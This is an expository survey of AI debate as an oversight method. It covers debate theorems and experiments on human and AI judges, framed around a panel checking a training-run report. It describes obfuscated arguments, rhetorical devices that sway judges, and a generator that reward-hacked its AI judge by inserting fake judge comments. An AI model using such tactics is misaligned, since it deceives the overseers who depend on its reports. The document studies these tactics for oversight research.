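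With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. An image counted as a win only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies. In these games, the liar had to name its digit in advance. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

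The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, so the experiment tested selective evidence but not fabrication. Language models have since served as both debaters and judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that adding an opponent made it harder for a model to learn to fool a weaker AI judge on mathematics problems, although without a word limit the opponent itself learned to fool the judge.

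### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters, unlike those in the theorem, cannot find every well-hidden flaw, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano had been testing debate with people arguing about physics problems, and had found remedies for several dishonest tactics. One remedy, for ambiguity, was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate that does not know what has been said since. A liar then cannot safely reinterpret an early statement to suit a later point, because the copy may interpret it differently.

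They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion, built so that both debaters know there is an error but neither knows where. For example, a number several hundred digits long might be the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this by saying that there is no factor below some number X and no factor above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, so the halving that worked on the logs fails here. If the honest debater guesses, the liar splits the chosen range again, and the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that really does contain no factor.

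Barnes and Christiano think a real debate would still work in this example, since the honest debater could explain why the liar's argument is suspicious. The physics debates worried them more, because the dishonest arguments looked much like the honest ones. In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. By the end, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

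The same thing could happen with the training-run report if the dispute were about how to interpret the logs. Suppose the organization admits that the total was over the cap, but argues that 200 of the jobs were tests that don't count as training, and that without them the run was just under the cap. The overseer's AI might be confident from the finished model's abilities that at least one of those jobs was training, without knowing which one. If only one was, and it is enough to put the run over the cap, a panel that checks one job at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it, and a panel that checks 20 has a 10% chance.

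The panel can't simply side with the doubter either, because a dishonest opponent could also claim that a true argument contains an error somewhere. Nearly every step the panel checks will be correct even in a dishonest argument, so the panel will accept some lies if it trusts long arguments and reject some truths if it distrusts them.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that real debaters can establish only claims whose full argument they could have written out and checked. In complexity terms, this limits debate to the class MA (roughly NP with a judge who may use randomness), well short of the PSPACE originally promised. The problem is worst when an AI reaches its answer using its own concepts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such reasoning can be short but may become too long for the AI to produce when it is broken into steps a person can judge.

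### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this limit and design a debate that works within it. The first debater writes out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The second debater reads all of it and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because the whole argument is written down, any flaw must be in a step that the second debater can read. The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

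The theorem assumes that a complete, human-checkable argument exists and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgments. For questions on which people disagree, it also assumes that a small change in the probability that people agree with any given step changes the probability of the final conclusion by at most *K* times as much. The required number of judgments grows with the square of *K*.

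A fixed number of judgments can still be large. In one of the paper's examples, two debaters review studies on caffeine and learning. The first excludes a study as flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree. The second objects, so the judge polls people to check the estimate. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol has to measure the share who agree to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million judgments with the constants as printed (192 × 150² × ln 100). Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, so fewer might be enough. The theorem allows judges to be inconsistent, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if judges are reliably wrong about certain questions. A debater might learn to exploit those errors.

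*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate the judge needs to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that the judge must inspect, across the input and the debaters' statements, to be sure of the right answer. In the main protocol, one debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other names a step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the step's name, claimed result and two inputs, which takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a computation with *s* steps.

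With the logs, this replaces the ten rounds of halving with a single round. The organization's AI publishes a figure for every record, and the overseer's AI points out the false figure. Identifying one record out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, one for each of the earlier splits. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs to inspect only about twenty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this logarithmic amount of reading suffices for every question that debate can efficiently decide. But they again assume debaters of unlimited ability, so the result does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. They list real language models and debaters with limited computing power among the open problems. Reading twenty bits could also take much longer than twenty minutes, because one bit might stand for a judgement that takes an engineer all afternoon.

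### Judging arguments that are too long to write out

When nobody can write out the whole argument, the honest side needs a way to win without finding the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller claims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one and argues that its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimates are, but only if it correctly says whether they are too high or too low.

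Suppose one of the 200 jobs is misclassified and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each classification a 99.5% chance of being correct while maintaining that at least one is wrong. The prover cannot locate the error, so it has no particular estimate to attack. An honest estimator can therefore defeat a lying prover without solving the hard problem hidden in the argument, although it needs more computation than the prover uses. The extra computation grows very quickly with *q*, the number of parts in each split, because the formula contains the factor 2^(3*q*). This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to divide the 200 jobs into small groups.

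The theorem shows that an honest prover wins if it can split its claim into parts that it can answer and that support a stable conclusion, meaning one that small changes in the parts' probabilities cannot change much. It also shows that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's winnings low even if the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore sometimes rejects a true but unstable argument, which is the safer mistake for an overseer but harms an organization that has told the truth. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

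The protection against liars holds only on average over many questions. That is enough for training an AI, but a panel ruling on a single report needs assurance about that report. The successful estimator also depends on the prover's strategy, so someone has to train it against that prover, and an overseer may have no chance to do this with the organization's AI.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both limitations. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into parts and states whether each is true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to individual parts, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part, so he does not need to know which part is false. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever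 the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question.

Their example is a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. If Alice claims that two-thirds do when most do not, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob randomly picks one of the papers she counts as supporting, he therefore has at least a 1-in-4 chance of picking a misreported one. If the argument has three levels of this kind, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching her, and about 190 debates catch her with 95% probability. With 99 papers or other items at each split, a full check would cover 970,299 items. But if Alice claims that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, one misreported paper changes the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

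Similar arithmetic applies to the training run. Suppose the organization reports that each of the 1,000 records shows 40% of peak speed. No record can exceed 100%, so if the run broke the cap, at least 298 records must be false. Without any AI, the panel could check ten records at random and catch the lie about 97% of the time. If the organization had instead reported a total of 9.99 × 10²⁵, also spread evenly, two false records could be enough to hide a breach, and ten random checks would find one of them only about 2% of the time. An overseer's AI that could read the records would still find them. If the AI could not read the records, the panel could require reported totals to stay well below the cap, or require a full inspection when they come close.

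Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. When one false item out of thousands can overturn a conclusion and nobody can tell which items are suspect, checking the conclusion will still take a lot of work. To get past this limit, researchers would need further assumptions about how people judge or how the debaters' limitations constrain them.

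A second debater may not be necessary when a claim is robust, meaning that a few wrong answers would not change the result. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one untrusted AI can prove the result of such a computation to a judge who makes a small number of spot checks. Theorists have known since the 1990s that a judge who questions a single prover at random can decide any problem in PSPACE, but the proof breaks down when some steps depend on human judgement, and requiring robustness is one way to repair it. Chen and colleagues wanted an alternative to debate because debate assumes that the two AIs are equally able, that both have the right incentives and that one of them is truthful. Their own method requires the parties to specify the whole computation in advance, but inspections rarely follow a fixed plan.

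### What a safety case would need, and what an inspection has

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues wrote a first attempt at one that relies on debate, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest. The case rests on four assumptions:

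1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means being mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

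The first assumption would be less likely to hold in an inspection because the debaters come from different sources. A company can have one model play both sides, which makes them equally strong. In an inspection, the organization's AI will probably be stronger, and Irving and colleagues warn that a debater who is too strong may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

The second assumption depends on the judge, the evidence and the absence of obfuscated arguments, all of which are harder to guarantee when the organization chooses how to present its case. The original game also lets both debaters give the same answer, so neither ever has to lie, whereas the organization's AI has to defend whatever the organization has reported. But an inspection only needs the overseer's AI to be able to win when the report is false, which is a more modest goal than making the organization's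 AI honest.

The overseer has little control over whether the third assumption holds, because it cannot retrain the organization's AI. It could keep training its own AI, but it would have little feedback on past verdicts.

The fourth assumption fits an inspection worst. A company can survive a few bad results from a research agent that does thousands of small tasks, but a panel may have to make a single ruling on whether a model was legal to build. The panel could leave room to correct a mistake by making its first ruling provisional and keeping the model out of use until auditors have checked the records it relied on.

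## Do people judge more accurately after watching AI debates?

The theorems about debate assume a judge who makes the final check correctly. Since 2022, several research groups have measured how often people do so. Their results range from no benefit to a gain of 28 percentage points in accuracy, because they gave the debaters different advantages over the judge and compared debate with different baselines.

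### Stories that the judge has not read

The early experiments used a reading test. The debaters had read a long text that the judge had not, and the judge used their arguments to answer a multiple-choice question about it. This hidden-text design is convenient because the researchers know the right answer, the judge does not, and the test doesn't require an AI that is smarter than people.

The design creates an information gap but no capability gap, since the judge would probably answer correctly if given the text. A panel is in much the same position when its members have no time to read the records of a training run but its AI has read them all. However, both debaters in these experiments know the same text, so the results provide little evidence about a dispute in which only the organization's AI has seen the logs.

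The first experiments showed no improvement. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew the text write a convincing case for a right answer and for a wrong one. Other people then chose between the two answers, and reading the arguments did not make them more accurate. This may have been because neither side had replied to the other, so largely the same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). People were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

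A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reported a better result with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates, compared with 74% after questioning a single human consultant. The researchers estimated that no judge could be expected to exceed about 92.5%. Because the debaters and judges were all human, there was no capability gap between them, so the 84% is a nearly pure measure of how well debate works across an information gap.

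Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when AI models did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies. The models quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. They were also much worse than people at defending a wrong answer, which made consultancy look safer than it was. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI out-argued champion debaters, suggest that this weakness can't be relied on today.

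Judges varied a good deal in accuracy. The more accurate half were each right in at least 90% of the human debates, and the best two, both members of the research team, made no mistakes in the 36 they judged. Luck may explain some of this, since a judge who is right 84% of the time has about a 4% chance of judging 18 debates without a mistake. But the researchers also thought more careful judging would have prevented many of the errors in debates, and they did not think the same of the errors in consultancies.

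By 2024, models had improved enough for their debates to help people judge more accurately. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported that people judging AI debates about stories they couldn't read were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The result for debaters is the most hopeful finding in the literature for an overseer who faces a very persuasive organization, although both sides in those debates had become more persuasive together.

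Khan and colleagues chose the 21 judges because their answers agreed with other people's and they explained their reasoning well, so they were not typical members of the public. Even so, they differed widely in how often they caught a consultant who was defending a wrong answer, and differed less in debates. When a panel hears only the organization's side, its chance of catching a false claim therefore depends heavily on which inspectors are on it.

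### Claims that people already have opinions about

Inspectors may already trust or distrust the organization they are inspecting, whereas people have no strong feelings about a story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with prior opinions. They selected 68 participants from 650 candidates; half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The participants judged factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, supplied with reference sources, argued for and against each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy of GPT-4o defended one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

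On COVID-19 claims, debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). The latest version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, which suggests a smaller advantage on climate.

The results give no reason to think that debate works better on people who start with mainstream views than on sceptics, because it raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. According to the paper's summary, debate helped people with mainstream views most, by up to 15.2 points, and sceptics by 4.7, but those figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. The groups reacted differently to a lone consultant. Accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among people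 with mainstream views and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics.

In the consultancy sessions, the share of judges with the right answer rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended a falsehood. The 60% average depends on consultants being wrong half the time, and an organization's briefings may be false much less often than that. If fewer than about 30% were false and an oversight panel behaved like these judges, the panel would make more correct rulings by listening to the organization alone than by holding debates (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% ≈ 70%). But the panel's purpose is to catch false briefings, and it would get 63% of those wrong.

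Debate also met the standard of leaving judges at least as accurate as they would have been without any persuasion, but their confidence was still a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

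Inspectors who do their own research may only confirm what they expect. Over several weeks, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into an invented language. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, researched the question online and estimated again. Half also had a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its argument.

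The research questions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when those answers were wrong. They knew that the model was usually right, which gave them a reason to believe it and perhaps to stop looking once they found something that agreed with it. Neither group saw a debate, so the experiment is not evidence against debate.

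Recchia and colleagues suggest that the ideal judge would start out neutral and not know which answer the untrusted AI favours. An inspector, however, always knows what the organization has reported. An oversight body could come closer to this ideal by removing the debaters' names from the transcript and giving it to staff who did not attend the briefing, although the arguments might still reveal who was speaking.

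### Correcting a judge who starts out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For one question, participants decided whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded some research into them and then lost interest.

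Each participant first chose between two general statements, in this case that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of at most 100 words, and answered again. The researchers asked them not to look anything up. Each person judged only one question, so what they learned from one debate could not affect their view of another.

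In each experiment, roughly half the participants believed the true general statement and half the false one. This balance matters because a group that is nearly all right has little room to improve, while in a group that is nearly all wrong, anything that makes people change their minds looks like a success. With both kinds of people, the researchers could count changes in each direction:

| What people saw | Right at first, then switched to wrong | Wrong at first, then switched to right | Accuracy before and after |
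|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 | 51.3% → 48.8% |

People who questioned a consultant were about as likely to change their minds when they had been right as when they had been wrong, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Among people who read a debate, it rose less, from 58 to 68.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the accuracy figures slightly overstate it. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if everyone had chosen their final answer by tossing a coin. In a group of this size, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss or than the consultancy group's 48.8%. The changes in individual answers are stronger evidence. After reading the debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong changed their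 answer, compared with only 11% of those who had been right, and coin tossing would not produce that difference.

Judges who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, while the others improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Carro and colleagues warn that neither change is significant on its own. If the pattern is real, a debate will often change the minds of a panel that starts with a false belief about an organization, but the panel will still be wrong more often than right.

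Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After a debate about the supersonic ban, for example, they might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time on the second question, compared with 50.6% on the first. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a debate about one training run might help inspectors judge the next.

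People who were more confident were somewhat more likely to be right in this experiment. Of the people who had answered the question their debate was about, 61.3% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more, 74.0% were right. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased this only to 75.0%, and just 27.6% of the judgments met it. A panel could act on confident verdicts and send auditors to check the rest, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts in this experiment were wrong.

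Other experiments give less reason to rely on judges' confidence. Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right 88% of the time, only four points above the average. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where debaters deliberately exploited people's biases, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

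### Panels of judges

Oversight bodies usually decide in groups. Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of majority voting by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 panels of three after the experiments ended. The members of each panel had read the same debate but had never voted together. The majority was right in 31 panels (43.1%) before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) afterwards.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to confident members' votes. Accuracy rose from 45.8% (33 panels) to 65.3% (47 panels), the best result of any of their procedures with people. But weighted and unweighted voting both gained 14 panels. The case for weighting votes is weak because its final two-panel lead was the same as before anyone read the debate.

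A short calculation shows how much to expect from a vote. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.576, this is 0.191 + 0.422 = 0.613, or about 61%. Three judges are therefore less than four points more accurate than one. Seven would reach about 66%, and reaching 90% would take around 70. The observed 62.5% is close to the prediction, but with only 72 panels, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

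Majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time. In the experiment, panels reached 83.3% accuracy when most members started with the true general belief, and 41.7% when most started with the false one. The body's choice of judges may therefore affect accuracy much more than its method of counting their votes.

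Judges who read the same debate also tend to make the same mistakes, because whatever misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others. Suppose half of all debates are clear, so that each judge is right 75% of the time, and half contain a misleading point that lowers this to 40%. A single judge would be right 57.5% of the time on average, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. A majority of three judges would be right about 60% of the time. A very large panel would be right in nearly every clear debate and wrong in nearly every misleading one, so it would be right only about 50% of the time, less often than a single judge.

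An oversight body could reduce this problem by giving each member a different debate on the same question, so that a misleading point that happened to come up in one debate would not influence every member. This would not help if every debate relied on the same altered log, or if the overseer's AI missed the same flaw each time.

Group discussion, which committees often hold before voting, did not make judges more accurate in one experiment. The 127 participants read a debate and answered the question, then joined a text chat with one to three other judges for 3 to 10 minutes and answered again. The share of right answers rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, although this gain was not statistically significant. After the chat, the share was 62.2%, since six people had corrected a mistake and seven had abandoned a right answer. The discussion mainly made people more confident,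 raising their average confidence from 66 to 71.

In another version, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of three people. Discussion may be more useful on a real panel, whose members have different training and can request a document when they disagree, than it was for these participants, who were strangers typing for a few minutes. A sensible precaution is for panel members to write down their votes before they deliberate, so that they don't mistake the confidence they gain from talking for new evidence.

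### AI judges

Expert attention is expensive, so an oversight body might prefer to have an AI judge most debates and pass only the difficult ones to people. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, all less capable than the debaters by the researchers' measure. They asked each model the question first, showed it the debate and asked again:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate (%) | Accuracy after debate (%) |
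|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were clearly larger than chance. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could not improve their accuracy much. The three small models at the bottom all did worse after the debate, and Llama's and Gemma's verdicts depended heavily on which side spoke first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. An overseer can easily catch this fault by running each debate in both orders and distrusting a judge whose verdict changes.

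To imitate judges who start out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate usually helped the models assigned the true belief. Among those assigned the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been assigned. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

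Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. When consensus was not required, copies that were right but in the minority gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while copies that were wrong and in the minority adopted it only 17.7% of the time.

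In seven-member panels that mixed five different models and gave them different personal backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they cannot tell which made the difference. Either explanation is a reason for an oversight body not to use seven copies of one model as a jury.

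### Why the experiments disagree

Hiding the text from judges cannot by itself explain the disagreement, because both studies did so, yet Parrish and colleagues found no gain and Khan and colleagues found a gain of 28 points. Letting judges ask questions also doesn't seem to matter much, since Khan and colleagues saw no significant difference between debates that people only read and debates they could take part in. The remaining possible explanations are longer exchanges, stronger debaters and more carefully chosen judges.

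Some of the disagreement comes from what debate is compared with. Debate has little advantage over consultancy when the consultant lies badly, as the AI consultants of 2023 did, and a larger one when the consultant lies well. Its advantage may therefore grow as models become more persuasive, even if judges of debates become no more accurate. An overseer should also want to know how well people judge with no AI arguing. Compared with that baseline, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in the study by Rahman and colleagues and 28 in the study by Khan and colleagues.

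How much evidence judges could see probably matters most. Accuracy after debate was highest (84% and 88%) when debaters could quote from a story, so the judge saw some of the text. It was 70% when debaters cited reference sources, and 58% when judges had little more than each side's word. In the supersonic debate, one side says that American regulators prohibited the flights in 1973 and the other says there was nothing to prohibit. A judge who isn't allowed to look it up can only decide which side sounds more believable. The experiments differ in so many other ways that this ordering could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if debate works mainly by directing the judge to the right evidence.

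None of these experiments with people isolates the effect of a capability gap. Carro and colleagues come closest, because their debaters were strong models and their judges were not experts. They argue that general ability is a broader and more realistic advantage than possession of a secret document. But their questions were hard only because the judges lacked certain facts. Anyone with a search engine could settle the supersonic question in a minute, so the researchers had to ask people not to use one. A proper test would give judges every relevant record on a problem they still could not solve, and see whether debate helped. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges had no such information gap and debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

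The judges were online workers, freelancers and, in Khan's study, a small group picked for their skill. None of these studies recruited inspectors, auditors or legislators. Such professionals might do better, since they are used to hearing from parties with something to hide and would have days to decide, while the COVID-19 judges took about 11 minutes. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, judges who considered themselves experts were no more accurate than the rest, so we shouldn't assume that professionals would be.

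An oversight body could test whether debates help its own inspectors. It could take old cases whose outcomes it knows but the inspectors don't, have two AI systems argue each one, and count how many false reports the inspectors accept with and without the debate. The test would also show which inspectors judge debates well, and evidence from Michael and colleagues suggests the differences between them may be large.

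## Can a debater win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses?

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. If a panel tends to believe whichever side says more, a debater can win by saying more, regardless of what the training logs contain. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. In most experiments with human judges, the debaters have been ordinary models instructed to argue for one side. An organization could instead let its AI practise on judges who resemble the panel.

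### Why predictable mistakes are worse than random ones

Debate training reinforces whatever persuades the judge, because the debaters get no other signal. Buhl and colleagues, who sketched the safety case based on debate, expect the judge's random errors to average out during training, since honest arguments will still win more often over thousands of debates. They worry about systematic errors, such as a weakness for emotional claims, and they don't know how many of these would be too many.

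The difference between random and predictable mistakes also matters in a single hearing. Suppose a debate about the training run could end on any of 200 detailed questions, and the panel would misjudge 1% of such questions. If its mistakes are random, a lying debater wins about 1% of the time, wherever the debate ends. If the panel always fails on the same questions and the liar knows which, the liar only needs one of them to be among the 200, and the chance of that is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The liar would not always reach such a question, because the opponent also influences where the debate goes. Even so, a small predictable weakness can help a liar far more than a small random one.

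Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic errors could let the dishonest side win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. A jury could help more here than it does with ordinary mistakes. If three judges each misjudge 1% of questions, and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on only about 0.03% of questions. The dishonest debater's chance of finding an ending that will be misjudged, among 200 possible endings, then falls from 87% with one judge to about 6%. Carro and colleagues' panels gained only a few points from voting, but this is poor evidence about the benefit because nobody had trained the debaters to look for those judges' weaknesses.

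It is optimistic to assume that the judges' weak spots are independent, since most people like confident and detailed answers. If all three judges have the same weak spots, the liar's chance stays at 87%.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether rhetoric changes people's verdicts when the evidence stays the same. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. The judges had not read the story. Each debater spoke three times and could interpret the facts but not invent any.

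The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to use a rhetorical device: anchoring (building the whole case around the facts in the debater's own opening), logical fallacies such as false dilemmas, legal or forensic jargon, or sheer length. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates.

The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. The first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when it had the device and 49.7% when its opponent did. The 8.6 figure is half that difference of about 17 points, so it may understate the practical advantage. Estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but each was based on about 75 people and none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore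 gives little guidance on which device a panel should fear most.

Part of the effect may come from how Liu and colleagues chose the debates. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge switched to the side with the device and none switched the other way. This probably made the debates more persuasive than average, although an organization could screen its own arguments the same way.

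A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches were not updated after the rewriting. If one side introduced a false dilemma, the other side never pointed it out, though such replies are the main reason to hold a debate. On the other hand, the devices were the same for every judge, whereas an organization that knows its inspectors could tailor the devices to them.

People were poor at noticing the rhetoric. They reported bias in 55% of the debates that had a rhetorical device and in 49% of those that had none. Only 30% correctly named the side using it. Those who did voted for that side less often than the others (48% versus 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit (52% versus 51%), because the truthful side used the devices half the time. A panel that penalizes slick presentation might therefore resist rhetoric without getting more cases right. Familiarity with the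 device did not help either.

The kind of evidence judges relied on seems to have mattered more. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Much of this difference came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which the thief's heels had left marks in a carpet. Judges who considered the marks mostly got it right, while many others focused on a colonel with large coat pockets. But relying on physical evidence did not make judges immune to the device, since those who did so still sided with the debater using it 69% of the time.

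In debates where one debater used a device, eight judges looked for contradictions in what they read. Only two of them sided with the debater who used the device, compared with 63% of the other judges who gave reasons. All eight were judging the easiest of the four stories, so this result justifies little more than running an experiment.

### What debaters learn when they train to win

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which devices to use. Two experiments in 2026 examined what debaters learn by themselves when a judge's verdict determines their reward.

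Kenton and colleagues trained a Google model on competition mathematics problems. The model alternated between generating solutions and criticising them. A smaller model, which could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself, judged whether the generator's answer was right. The researchers froze this judge so it could not learn. It voted eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

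When trained with the same judge but no critic, the generator soon learned to fool the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar failure when a model trains against its own judgments.

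Adding the critic prevented most of this. The judge's verdicts closely tracked the right answers for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6 |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| True answers instead of a judge | 77.3 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weakest and strongest methods. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is. They consider the lasting accuracy more important, because someone who trains a model without an answer key cannot tell when its accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

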